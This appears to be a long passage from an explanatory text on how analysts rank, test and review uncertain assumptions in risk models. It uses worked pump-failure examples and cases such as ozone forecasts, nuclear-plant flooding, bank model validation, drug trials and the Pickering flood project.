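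Analysts need a quick way to pick out the few assumptions that deserve detailed study. In pedigree scoring, experts judge how an assumption came about and how much it affects the result. In an assessment of assumption deviation risk, they estimate how wrong an assumption is and calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. The two methods can rank assumptions differently because analysts may all make the same badly wrong assumption, or disagree about one that hardly affects the decision.

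### Where a number comes from

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced pedigree scores in 1990 as part of NUSAP, a system for reporting the uncertainty of numbers used in policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the pumps, the numeral might be 1, the unit failures per 100 demands, and the spread 0.7 to 1.4. The assessment is a judgement about these figures, for example that they are somewhat optimistic. The pedigree describes how somebody produced the number and how well theory, data and colleagues support it. According to *NUSAP*, an entry in the methods catalogue of PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the system encourages criticism from both lay and expert users of the numbers.

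Experts score a pedigree by choosing from short descriptions in a table. Funtowicz and Ravetz's table for research results has scores from 0 to 4. A result gets a 4 for consensus if all colleagues except cranks accept it.

Kloprogge and colleagues designed a table for scoring how much room an assumption left for the analyst's values, because nobody can directly measure how far those values shaped it. They distinguish four ways an assumption can be value-laden: practical (a deadline forced a shortcut), epistemic (the analyst prefers a certain approach), disciplinary (her training suggested it) and socio-political (it suits her political views or interests). Experts give each assumption 0, 1 or 2 on six criteria, and a low score means a lot of room for values.

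| Criterion | Score of 2 | Score of 0 | Type of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Lack of time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without such limits, the analyst would have chosen something totally different | Practical |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative | Epistemic |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Ample alternatives | Epistemic |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have | Disciplinary, epistemic |
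| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Few would have | Socio-political |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Sensitive | Socio-political |

The experts score influence separately. An assumption gets 2 if it matters only locally in the calculation, 1 if it largely determines the result of one step, and 0 if it largely determines the final result. The analyst averages the six pedigree scores and plots each assumption on a diagnostic diagram, with the average on one axis and the influence on the other. The calculation's weak links are the assumptions nearest the "danger zone", the corner where the average is low and the influence is strong.

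Analysts first map the whole calculation, list its assumptions and choose the key ones to score. After scoring them, they examine why some scored badly and decide whether to replace those assumptions or repeat the calculation with alternatives. They then tell readers what the key assumptions are and how robust the result is.

### A four-hour test

Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on the forecasts of ozone and of changes in the growing season. To map the calculations, they interviewed the analysts, read background reports and used a database in which staff had recorded who passed which data to whom. The growing-season calculation had seven steps, from population and the economy through emissions, global temperature, local weather and soil moisture to the number of days on which plants can grow. The ozone calculation had five, from population and the economy to emissions, ozone levels,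 people's exposure, and finally deaths and emergency hospital admissions.

Two groups of experts then had four hours to complete the lists, choose the key assumptions and score them. The growing-season group chose 7 key assumptions from 23, and the ozone group chose 14 from 24. The study's summary gives the ozone figure as 4, but its detailed results list 14 key assumptions, 4 of which were weak links.

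The growing-season forecast also had four weak links: the choice of global climate model, the treatment of the carbon cycle, the choice of economic and emission scenarios, and the assumption that the length of the growing season was worth reporting. No measurement could disprove the last of these, but another analyst might well have chosen a different indicator.

Small differences in scores decided which assumptions counted as weak links. For example, the growing-season group gave both the choice of scenarios and climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given rise in greenhouse gases) an average of 0.1 for influence, almost the strongest possible score. The scenarios averaged 1.1 on the pedigree criteria and became a weak link, while climate sensitivity averaged 1.2 and did not. PBL now recommends a five-point scale, because an expert who wanted to give 0.5 had to choose between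 0 and 1. The finer scale would make individual scores more precise, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements between experts.

### Who was in the room

Kloprogge and colleagues warn that the results, including the number of key assumptions, depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session. Members of the growing-season group found it hard to rank assumptions individually because they knew too little about the climate model, so they discussed them together and stopped at seven. In the ozone group, members each ranked their own top seven, and the researchers counted every assumption that anyone had chosen as key, including one that only one person had chosen, in seventh place.

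Attendance may have mattered more. The researchers had planned for eight people in the ozone group, but three cancelled, which left parts of the calculation without an expert. Three of the group's four weak links were assumptions that the experts added during the workshop. The researchers' own list, based on interviews and reading, didn't include these three, so ranking that list alone would have missed most of the weak links. The three absent experts might have added others. People may also overrate an assumption they have just thought of.

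The workshop also provides some evidence about the effect of discussion. The ozone group discussed seven of its key assumptions before scoring them, then ran out of time, and members scored the other seven alone. The standard deviation of the scores for a criterion, a measure of how much the experts disagreed, averaged about 0.3 for the assumptions they had discussed and 0.6 for the others. Members may have agreed more because they had heard the same facts, or because they followed whoever spoke most confidently. The scores of five people, including a facilitator who had helped design the method, are not enough to tell which.

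Participants had the most trouble judging agreement among stakeholders. Sometimes they had no idea, and sometimes the answer depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Some suggested inviting stakeholders to score the assumptions themselves. Few farmers or patients could score a technical assumption about atmospheric chemistry, but Kloprogge and colleagues report a suggestion, made at a workshop on waste incineration, that stakeholders choose an expert they trust to take part for them.

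### How wrong can an assumption be?

In 2013, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven proposed treating the possibility that an assumption is wrong as a risk in its own right, which he called assumption deviation risk. The analyst describes how reality might deviate from the assumption and what would follow, says how likely that is, and judges how strong the knowledge behind these statements is, whereas a plain "what if" calculation covers only the consequences.

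An analyst could examine endless deviations from a long list of assumptions. Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*, therefore start from the safety objective and ask how large a deviation would violate it. In their example of an offshore installation, they look for assumptions about its structure and operation, its safety barriers and the consequences of an accident.

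Bani-Mustafa and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Suppose that an assumption sets a quantity in the model to p, and that experts believe its true value is p_true. The believed deviation is

D = (p_true − p) / p

A positive D means that the analysts have understated the risk, and a negative D means that they have overstated it. The margin of deviation μ is the percentage by which p could rise before the calculated risk reaches its limit. Where an assumption affects several quantities, the method raises them all by the same percentage. If the model calculates the risk as f(p), μ is the solution of

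f((1 + μ)p) = limit

The analyst then subtracts D from μ. A negative answer means that the error the experts expect would push the risk over the limit.

The pump engineer can do this for her assumption that each pump fails on 1 demand in 100. Her calculated risk is 0.0001 and the limit is 0.0002. The failure rate enters the calculation twice, so

(1 + μ)² × 0.0001 = 0.0002

and μ is about 41%. If experts think the pumps really fail 1.2 times in 100, D is 20%, and μ − D is 21%. The risk rises to 0.000144, which is still acceptable. If they think the pumps fail 1.5 times in 100, D is 50%, μ − D is −9%, and the risk of 0.000225 is too high.

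The same method works when a utility compares two designs. One design's risk becomes the limit for the other, so μ is how far an assumption can be wrong before the ranking reverses.

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also ask experts how likely the assumption is to be wrong and how strong their knowledge is. To rate their knowledge, the experts score five criteria from 1 to 3, and the analyst takes a weighted average. Understanding of the phenomenon counts for 42%, agreement among peers and the experts' own competence for 16% each, and availability of reliable data and realism of the assumptions for 13% each. An average above 2.3 counts as strong knowledge, and 1.6 or below as weak. A flow diagram combines all these answers into a rating of very critical, not very critical or not critical.

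### Ten assumptions about a flooded nuclear plant

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues tested the method mainly on the French electricity company EDF's model of how a river flood could damage a nuclear plant. The full model contains thousands of possible failures, so they used a smaller one that reproduces about 68% of the risk. They examined ten assumptions, including these four.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | D | μ | μ − D | Knowledge | Rating |
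|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood records can be extrapolated to flows never observed | 50% | 50% | 24.22% | −25.78% | Strong | Very critical |
| A flood is certain to cause clogging | 30% | 90% | 35.11% | −54.89% | Moderate | Very critical |
| Nobody can predict or filter out the clogging | 70% | −90% | 26.40% | 116.40% | Weak | Not very critical |
| Clogging disables the cooling and spray systems | 5% | 5% | 26.40% | 21.40% | Strong | Not critical |

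The extrapolation and the disabling of the cooling systems have similar margins, but they get opposite ratings because the experts thought the extrapolation could be off by 50% and the other assumption by only 5%. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would have made them look about equally important.

The extrapolation got the worst rating even though the experts' knowledge was strong. In this method, strength of knowledge means how well founded the experts' view of the error is, so strong knowledge that an assumption is badly wrong is a reason to act. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues make this less clear when they define the "very critical" level as resting on weak knowledge.

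All four conservative assumptions were classified as "not very critical". The experts believed that correcting them would lower the risk, but had only weak knowledge to support that belief.

The ratings show how the method works, but they are not reliable findings about the plant, because every margin depends on a limit that Bani-Mustafa and colleagues chose for illustration. They set it at 1.6 in 100 million because they were modelling only part of the plant's risk. Doubling the limit would have raised the margin for clogging from 35% to about 170%, and even a 90% error would have been acceptable.

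The paper's text also gives D = −50% for the assumption that nobody can predict or filter out the clogging, while its results table gives −90%. More seriously, the paper defines level 1 as very critical and level 3 as not critical, but its discussion of the results swaps the meanings. A manager who relied on the discussion would investigate the two least critical assumptions and trust the four most critical ones.

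Some of the numbers can't be right either. The analysts assume that a flood is certain to cause clogging, so the true probability can't be 90% higher. It can only be lower, so D should be negative and the assumption should count as conservative.

The margins contain another error. The small model adds up the probabilities of five combinations of failures. Clogging is part of all five, but a flood that cuts off the outside power supply is part of only one. Making clogging 10% more likely therefore raises the total risk at least as much as making that flood 10% more likely. The flood's margin must then be at least as large as clogging's 35.11%, but Bani-Mustafa and colleagues give 24.22%. With a margin of at least 35.11%, one of the four "very critical" assumptions, that statistical models can predict river floods (D = 30%), would no longer push the risk over the limit. The extrapolation still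 would if the combination containing the flood makes up more than about 70% of the modelled risk.

These mistakes can be corrected without changing the method, but they show that a reader should recalculate a percentage reported to two decimal places before relying on it, especially when it started as an expert's rough guess.

### Assumptions that have no number

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues exclude assumptions about a model's structure and assumptions that nobody can express as a number. This leaves out some of the most important ones, such as the pump engineer's structural assumption that her pumps fail independently. She can try to express it as a number, but the answer depends on which number she chooses.

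She could say that she has set the share of failures with a common cause to zero. If the true share is 5%, D is 0.05 divided by zero, which is undefined. Increasing zero by any percentage still gives zero, so the margin is infinite and her worst assumption looks perfectly safe.

Alternatively, she could state the assumption as a 0.01 chance that the second pump fails once the first has failed. With a 5% share of common causes, the true value is about 0.059, and the regulator allows at most 0.02. D is now 490%, μ is 100%, and μ − D is −390%. No other assumption on her list is likely to give a value of μ − D nearly as low.

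The method also examines one assumption at a time, as its designers acknowledge. Suppose two quantities each multiply the whole risk and each have a margin of 35%. If the true value of each is 20% higher than assumed, each passes the test, but together they raise the risk by 44% and break the limit. An analyst can partly guard against this by using the experts' values of D to correct all the assumptions at once and checking the total.

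Pedigree scoring can handle structural assumptions. The growing-season group could score the choice of climate model, and even the choice of what to forecast, without expressing either as a number. But the influence score is only an estimate on a three-point scale, and it isn't tied to a decision. A score of 0 means the assumption largely determines the result, but it doesn't show whether a realistic change to the assumption would make an acceptable risk unacceptable.

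The engineer could therefore use pedigree scores to shorten the whole list, then calculate margins for the assumptions that are naturally expressed as numbers. She should list the structural assumptions separately, so that readers don't mistake a missing margin for a safe one.

### When a good average hides a fatal flaw

An analyst who averages an assumption's scores is assuming that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, just as the decision analysts in an earlier example assumed that a saving could make up for a loss of safety. This is often untrue. A fictive assumption is still fictive even if the analyst had plenty of time and all her colleagues would have made the same one.

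The ozone workshop shows the effect. The table gives the group's average scores for six of the key assumptions. An influence score of 0 means the strongest influence.

| Assumption | Plausibility | Average of the six criteria | Influence | Weak link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In going from ozone levels to health effects, only the relative risk is uncertain | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The global background level of ozone stays constant | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
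| The worst weather for ozone now will also be the worst in future | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Emission factors and growth develop in harmony across Europe | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Changes in other pollutants don't alter ozone's effect on health | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| Ozone is spread evenly over each 50-kilometre square | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |

All five experts rated the assumption about other pollutants as fictive or speculative, and nearly all thought it largely determined the result. It was still not listed as a weak link because it scored well on other criteria. Every expert thought that many peers would have made the same assumption, and that time and money had hardly affected the choice. The assumption about European emissions was listed as a weak link, even though every expert found it acceptable and the group thought it less influential.

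Kloprogge and colleagues' score is the wrong guide to which assumption might make the forecast wrong. They could fairly reply that they were looking for assumptions that an analyst's values could have influenced, and that her values can't have mattered much if she had hardly any alternatives and her peers would all have made the same choice. But agreement among peers is especially misleading when the aim is to find errors. If all pump engineers learn to multiply failure rates, the assumption that failures are independent gets full marks for peer agreement because everyone makes the same mistake.

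They also recognise that an average loses information. For each assumption, they draw a diagram with six segments, each green up to the lowest score given, amber where the experts disagree and red beyond the highest score. The assumption about other pollutants would have a completely red segment for plausibility. They advise analysts to consider replacing any assumption that has a completely red segment, so a careful analyst would eventually notice this one. But they also tell analysts to concentrate on assumptions near the danger zone, and they use the average to identify those assumptions.

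Averaging causes the same problem in the flooding study. An assumption could score the minimum of 1 for both data and realism and 3 for everything else. Its weighted average would be

0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 3 = 2.48

which counts as strong knowledge. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues took four of their five criteria from a 2009 paper by Flage and Aven, who had a stricter rule. As Flage and Berner (2018) explain in *Treatment and Communication of Uncertain Assumptions in (Semi-)quantitative Risk Assessments*, knowledge counts as strong under that rule only if every relevant condition holds. The phenomenon must be well understood, the assumptions very reasonable, the data plentiful and reliable, and the experts in broad agreement.

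Strict rules can also flag too many assumptions. If one very low score were enough to make an assumption a weak link, ten of the ozone group's 14 key assumptions would qualify, because each averaged 0.2 or less on at least one criterion. A narrower rule might work better. Five of the 14 had a plausibility of zero, and an analyst could start with the most influential of those, which would put the assumption about other pollutants near the top.

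Eisinger and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Bergen flood study and rated the knowledge behind each one as low, medium or high on four criteria. An assumption could count as low risk only if it had at least two highs and no lows. Ten assumptions met that standard, seven were medium risk and six were high risk. However, the rules don't cover an assumption with two highs and two lows, and an assumption with one low and three mediums fits the definitions of both medium and high risk.

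They also had no access to the models behind the study, so they couldn't judge how much any assumption influenced the results. One of the low-risk assumptions was that 60% of the world's population will live in urban areas by 2030. It is well supported, but a map of where Bergen floods would hardly change if it were false. Ranking assumptions by knowledge alone can identify the weakly supported ones, but not which of those have the most effect on the results.

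### Keeping the judgements separate

Keeping the scores separate also avoids misleading averages. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Comparing and integrating the NUSAP notational scheme*, found strong parallels between NUSAP and the way risk analysts describe risk, and proposed using NUSAP's diagrams in risk assessments. They also combined NUSAP with assumption deviation risk in one table. The numeral and unit give the assumed value, the spread becomes a set of possible deviations, the assessment becomes the probability of each deviation, and the pedigree becomes the strength of knowledge. The table also has a column for the effect on the calculated risk, which isn't one of NUSAP's five parts.

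Flage and Berner use this format for a Norwegian terminal where ferries take on liquefied natural gas. The knowledge scores run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and cover understanding, data, expert agreement and realism, in that order.

| Assumed value | Knowledge | Possible deviation | Probability | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people take part in refuelling | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 fewer | Low | Low |
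| | | 2 more | Low | High |
| Sunlight of 100 watts per square metre during a leak | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 500 more | High | Low |
| | | 1,000 more | Moderate | Low |

A manager can see from this that the sunlight figure is probably wrong but hardly matters, and that the number of people is probably right but worth controlling. A single score for each assumption could easily have made the two look alike. But the table doesn't rank the assumptions, so a manager with 50 of them would have to compare 50 sets of entries.

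Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, sort assumptions into groups that call for different treatment. The analyst asks whether a deviation from the assumption is likely, whether it would change the risk much, and whether strong knowledge supports these answers. Berner and Flage tested the scheme on a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry and concluded that it gave systematic guidance after some adjustments.

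The ferry terminal example shows how the treatments differ. The analysts assumed that nobody would weld or do other hot work during refuelling. They had good reason to think this was true and that an exception would matter little, so they only needed to include it in the list of assumptions. Wind speed and direction vary a lot and strongly affect where leaking gas goes. Because good weather records were available, the analysts used a probability distribution for the wind instead of assuming a single value.

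The time needed to detect and stop a leak was a harder assumption. The analysts' best judgement was 90 seconds, but they thought a much longer time was possible, and some stakeholders argued for about 36 seconds. Because a deviation from the assumed time was likely, important and poorly understood, Flage and Berner suggest calculating the risk for a range of 36 to 300 seconds. Using a range takes more work than using one value, and sorting the assumptions shows where that work is worthwhile.

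Entries such as "low" and "high" are judgements, and they can contain the tacit assumptions that Flage and Askeland describe. An expert who says two extra people are unlikely to be at the terminal may be taking for granted that the operator will never train new staff during refuelling. Analysts can't rank that assumption unless somebody adds it to the list.

It is also unclear how often these rankings put the right assumption at the top. Most participants who assessed the Dutch workshop found it useful, and several said it gave them unexpected insights, but neither that test nor the flooding study compared its ranking with assumptions that later proved false. Researchers could now make that comparison for the ozone forecast, because its analysts calculated figures for 2010 and 2020 as well as 2030. They could check which of the 14 key assumptions have failed so far, whether the assumption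 about other pollutants is among them, and how much each failure changed the result.

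## Testing and reviewing assumptions before the decision

The experts in the ozone workshop judged how much each assumption mattered without recalculating the forecast. An analyst with a working model can test an assumption's effect by changing it and rerunning the model. This is called sensitivity analysis, and its results can depend on whether the analyst changes the assumptions one at a time or together.

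### Changing two assumptions at once

Suppose the pump room has a drain and a flood door, and either a clear drain or a shut door is enough to keep the pumps dry when the river rises. If the drain is blocked and the door is open, flooding stops both pumps 1 in every 2,000 times they are needed. The engineer's model assumes the drain is clear and the door is shut. The table gives the risk of losing both pumps in each case.

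| | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Drain clear | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Drain blocked | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

If she tests the assumptions one at a time, first blocking the drain in the model, then clearing it and opening the door, the risk stays at 0.0001 both times. She would conclude that neither assumption matters. But if she blocks the drain and opens the door together, the risk rises to three times the regulator's limit of 0.0002. Analysts call this an interaction, because the effect of one assumption depends on the other.

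An analyst who changes ten yes-or-no assumptions one at a time will try only 11 of their 1,024 combinations. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) borrows a comparison from a book on averages: nobody can test a scaffold of connected stairs by shaking one stair at a time. The paper reports that published sensitivity analyses, even in leading journals, usually change one assumption at a time.

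A large model has too many combinations to run them all, so analysts draw a random sample of combinations and run the model on each. They then divide up the variance of the results, which measures how widely the results spread. The share that comes from one input alone is its first-order Sobol index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the model's result and X is the input. If the engineer gives the drain a 10% chance of being blocked and the door a 10% chance of being open, independently of each other, each has a first-order index of 1/11, or about 9%. The interaction accounts for the other 82% of the spread, which an analyst who calculated only first-order indices would leave unexplained. A total index, which adds the interactions an input takes part in, is 91% for both the drain and the door. The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful because somebody might prop the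 door open to run a hose to the blocked drain.

The indices can also change over time. *VECMAtk* (2020) describes a set of tools for testing simulations and applies them to six inputs of an epidemic model for the London borough of Brent. During the first twenty days, five of the six inputs had a significant effect on the number of deaths.

In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues carried out a much larger analysis of CovidSim, an epidemic model that the British government had partly relied on when choosing its COVID-19 policy in March 2020. They found that the model's results were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 inputs, and that it could magnify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Three inputs accounted for up to two-thirds of the variation in results: how long infected people take to become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how soon infected people isolate. Two of these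 concern behaviour, so better laboratory data would have left much of the uncertainty in place. The model also fitted observed data poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that analysts had to examine the model's structure and the scenarios it was given, as well as test its inputs.

### Assumptions that varying the inputs cannot test

Boden and McKendrick (2017) explain in *Model-Based Policymaking* that an analyst who varies a model's inputs doesn't learn how the result would change with a different model. As with the ammonia teams, agreement between several models may not help much either, because their builders may share data and methods.

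An analyst can also replace a structural assumption and rerun the model. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) gives results for a COVID-19 simulation.

| Original assumption | Replacement | Change in peak infections | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mixes evenly | People mix within networks | +14.9% | +8,855 |
| Immunity is permanent | Immunity wanes (180 days) | +22.3% | +15,240 |
| Most cases are mild | Most cases are severe | +8.1% | +31,100 |

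The assumption about immunity matters most when planning for the peak, and the one about severity matters most when trying to limit deaths. The analyst therefore has to know which result the decision depends on before she can say which assumption matters. The table also shows the effect of each change only separately, so it can't show how the changes interact.

This works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of. Saltelli and colleagues describe a safety model for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury radioactive waste. The model combined 286 smaller models, and its safety case depended on water taking a long time to seep down to the waste. The modellers allowed for seepage of between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, which suggested that some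 water moved about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water can run quickly through cracks.

A later attempt to confirm the chlorine measurements was inconclusive, so the 3-metre figure may be wrong. But a sensitivity analysis limited to values between 0.02 and 1 millimetre could not have shown whether it was, however many combinations it included.

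### Auditing the model as well as its inputs

Saltelli and colleagues therefore propose sensitivity auditing, a set of seven rules that extends sensitivity analysis to the people who built the model, their purpose and how they framed the question.

| Rule | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use | Ask whether somebody is using the model to impress or confuse people, as clergy once used Latin |
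| Hunt for assumptions | List the stated and unstated ones, including any that the model's users have forgotten |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Check whether somebody has understated the uncertainty in the inputs to make the result look firm |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Test the result before a critic does |
| Aim for transparency | Let outsiders repeat the calculation |
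| Do the right sums | Ask whether the model answers the right question, and whose views the framing leaves out |
| Focus the analysis | Test the one result the decision needs, with all the assumptions varying together |

They illustrate the method with a Dutch estimate of how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines cause. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between the disease and living near power lines. A ministry then asked RIVM, the public health institute, to calculate how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. RIVM combined estimates of how many homes stood near power lines with relative risks from international studies. It estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year.

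De Jong and colleagues later took the calculation apart and found 35 assumptions, not all of which RIVM had stated. Experts, including some from RIVM, reviewed the list, added to it and ranked it by likely influence on the result. These five came top:

1. Magnetic fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia.
2. Power lines are the main reason some children are more exposed than others.
3. The average exposure over a long period is what causes the disease.
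4. There is a threshold for the effect.
5. The current in the year before diagnosis is typical of the period in which the disease developed.

The most influential assumptions were among the worst supported. The experts thought the most problematic ones were already in the numbers RIVM took from other disciplines, such as the relative risks, so an auditor who checked only RIVM's arithmetic would have missed them.

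The ministry had asked RIVM to make the assumption at the top of the list, so the estimate is the number of cases expected if the lines cause them. A reader who drops that condition will overstate the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the lines are the cause, and who expects no cases otherwise, should expect about 0.14 cases a year, or one every seven years. Varying the number of homes or the strength of the current would not show that the estimate depends on this assumption. But the experts estimated the influence of each assumption without rerunning the calculation, so the audit is better evidence of what RIVM assumed than of how far wrong its figure was.

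### Reviewers inside a bank

An audit changes a decision only if somebody has to listen to the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks made a version of the pump engineer's mistake. They sold bundles of as many as 2,000 mortgages and priced them with a formula that included how likely two borrowers were to default together. Saltelli and colleagues explain that this estimate came from a short period of rising house prices, when few borrowers defaulted. The formula stopped working when the housing bubble burst.

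The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced US guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that reviewers examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. The reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. Banks should also consider whether several of their models rely on the same assumption, since those models could then all fail together.

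The 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's guidance is less strict about who reviews a model. Under the 2011 version, validators were generally staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Now the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, whatever the bank's organisational structure. A bank could therefore use the colleague who understands the model best, but that colleague may share the developer's assumptions.

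The reviewers have no explicit veto. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, but it may start earlier if the business need is urgent. It should then tell the relevant stakeholders about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In practice, the bank's managers decide whether a doubtful assumption stops a model from being used. British rules, as summarised by Di Francesco and colleagues, make the board accountable for the bank's models and require an independent validation function to challenge them continually.

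The US guidance also doesn't count simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, as a model. If the pump engineer worked at a bank, the guidance would probably not cover her calculation that multiplies two failure rates, even though it contains her most important assumption.

### Reviewers who can refuse a medicine

Drug companies face an outside reviewer with more power. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry, adopted its M15 guideline on models in drug development on 29 January 2026. The guideline was written for models of how a drug and a disease behave in the body. In *Assumptions, Modeling and Risks*, Mielke, Akacha and colleagues (2026) propose using it for statistical models too.

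The example concerns two planned trials, A and B, of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each trial compares a new treatment with the same standard one. Survival data take years to accumulate, so the company wants to add trial B's data on the standard treatment to its analysis of trial A. The table follows the guideline's six main elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
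| Question of interest | The decision that the model should inform | Do patients live longer on the new treatment? |
| Context of use | What the model does and what other evidence there is | It adds data from trial B to trial A's own |
| Model influence | How much weight the model has among all the evidence | Medium |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | How badly patients could suffer | High |
| Model risk | The combination of influence and consequence | Medium |
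| Model impact | How far the approach departs from regulators' usual standards | Low |

The plan assumes that, after the company adjusts for known differences, patients on the standard treatment would survive equally long in either trial. This could be false if, for example, patients in trial B had better drugs available after their cancer returned. The company therefore sets conditions before it sees the data. It will not rely on the combined analysis if tests find a marked difference between the two groups on standard treatment. The borrowed data must not raise the effective number of deaths above 150% of the number in trial A. Trial A's own data must also point towards a benefit, with a one-sided p-value below 10%.

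The guideline encourages companies to discuss such plans with regulators early. This makes it harder for a company to drop an inconvenient condition later, because the regulator already knows which conditions were supposed to invalidate the method. The regulator can question any assumption and can refuse to approve the medicine. The guideline is written for applicants and does not cover the approval decision.

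The ratings still depend on judgement. Mielke and colleagues rate medium influence with high consequence as medium risk, but a regulator could reasonably call it high. The conditions need checking too. The company tests for differences on three outcomes at the 20% level. If the groups were alike and the tests were independent, at least one test would falsely show a difference 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The outcomes are related, so the real figure would be lower, but the company might often have to give up a sound analysis.

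Mielke and colleagues work for drug companies, which would benefit if regulators accepted such methods more readily, but their argument still deserves an answer. They point out that a cautious analysis using only trial A also has risks, because it could take longer to detect that a treatment helps or harms patients.

### When the people affected take part

Most models that inform public policy are never reviewed by anyone with the power to reject them. Boden and McKendrick note that public health models, unlike medicines, have few if any regulatory checks, and that nobody has to evaluate afterwards whether a model's advice worked. Before South Africa adopted a rapid tuberculosis test called Xpert, models predicted substantial health benefits. *Improving the quality of modelling evidence used for tuberculosis policy evaluation* (Menzies, McQuaid and colleagues, 2019) reports that later studies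 found only a modest effect on diagnosis and no statistically clear effect on deaths. The paper doesn't attribute this to a single assumption, but it describes guidance for modellers to consider the difficulties of introducing a policy in ordinary clinics and to have local people participate fully at every stage.

Saltelli and colleagues call this wider group of reviewers an extended peer community. Anyone who wants to help resolve the issue can join, with or without formal qualifications. Organisers can explain the model in layers, starting with what everyone needs to know and adding technical detail for those who want it.

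Outsiders can change what the analysts study. *Advancing the use of evidence in bouillon fortification policy discussions* (Tarini, Somé and colleagues, 2025) describes working groups in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Senegal that considered adding vitamins and minerals to stock cubes. Organisations concerned about salt made sure that the groups also looked at how much sodium people got from the cubes. But the groups could only make recommendations, and the health ministries decided. The groups' members were mostly officials, companies and organisations, so this is a weak test of what ordinary residents can contribute.

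A better test took place in Pickering, a small town in the Ryedale district of North Yorkshire that flooded four times between 1999 and 2007. The authorities had considered building flood walls through the town, but the scheme did not qualify for national funding. In 2007 a team of natural and social scientists formed the Ryedale Flood Research Group with local residents. *Doing flood risk science differently* (2011), by Stuart Lane, Nick Odoni and their colleagues, describes the work. The scientists and residents decided together what to model, rather than the scientists bringing a finished model for residents to comment on.

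The main assumption that changed was about where to stop the water. Earlier plans had concentrated on defences in the town, but the residents were interested in holding water back further up the valley. The group built a simple computer model of low earth banks, called bunds, along the streams above Pickering. The results suggested that the bunds could lower the flood peak in the town.

A government-funded project called Slowing the Flow took up the idea in 2009. By 2015 it had built one large bund, which can hold about 120,000 cubic metres of water, instead of the group's series of small ones. It had also planted trees and built 167 log dams in streams and 187 heather-bale dams on the moors. The project expected the town's annual chance of flooding to fall from 25% to 4% or less. After heavy rain in December 2015, it estimated that these measures had reduced the peak flow by 15% to 20%.

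That estimate also depends on a model, because nobody could observe the same storm without the dams. The research group doesn't deserve all the credit either, because a national review of the 2007 floods had recommended similar measures. But the case shows that residents can change a model's basic framing as well as correct its details. They could question every assumption, but the public bodies that funded and built the defences kept the power to approve or stop a scheme.

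### A record for the two pumps

Any of these reviewers could more easily question the pump engineer's assumption if she wrote it down with the information needed to check it.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | No more than 1% of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump. |
| Evidence | US records suggest about 4% for redundant pairs in general. They suggest about 0.8% for motor-driven pumps that normally run, but these two normally stand idle. Nobody has estimated the flood risk in this room. |
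| Owner | The operations manager, who can pay for changes to the room |
| Value at which the decision changes | About 1%, where the risk of losing both pumps reaches the limit of 0.0002 |
| Events that trigger a review | Water in the room; one fault or servicing mistake that affects both pumps; a new lubricant; building work upstream |

The record replaces the engineer's assumption of no shared causes with the weaker claim on which the decision depends, and shows that the evidence for even that claim is poor. At 4%, the risk is about 0.00049 and the design fails, but at 0.8%, it is about 0.00018 and the design just passes. The result therefore depends on which pumps in the US records resemble these two, and on the flood risk. The manager shouldn't approve the design until somebody has looked into both.

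The owner should be someone who can act on a warning. An analyst who has moved to another project may never hear about water in the room. Anyone who uses the figure also needs the record. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, stress that assumptions and uncertainties should not be lost when people feed one model's output into another. For example, if the plant's insurer uses 0.0001 in its own model, it needs the record.

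### Delay, paperwork and manufactured doubt

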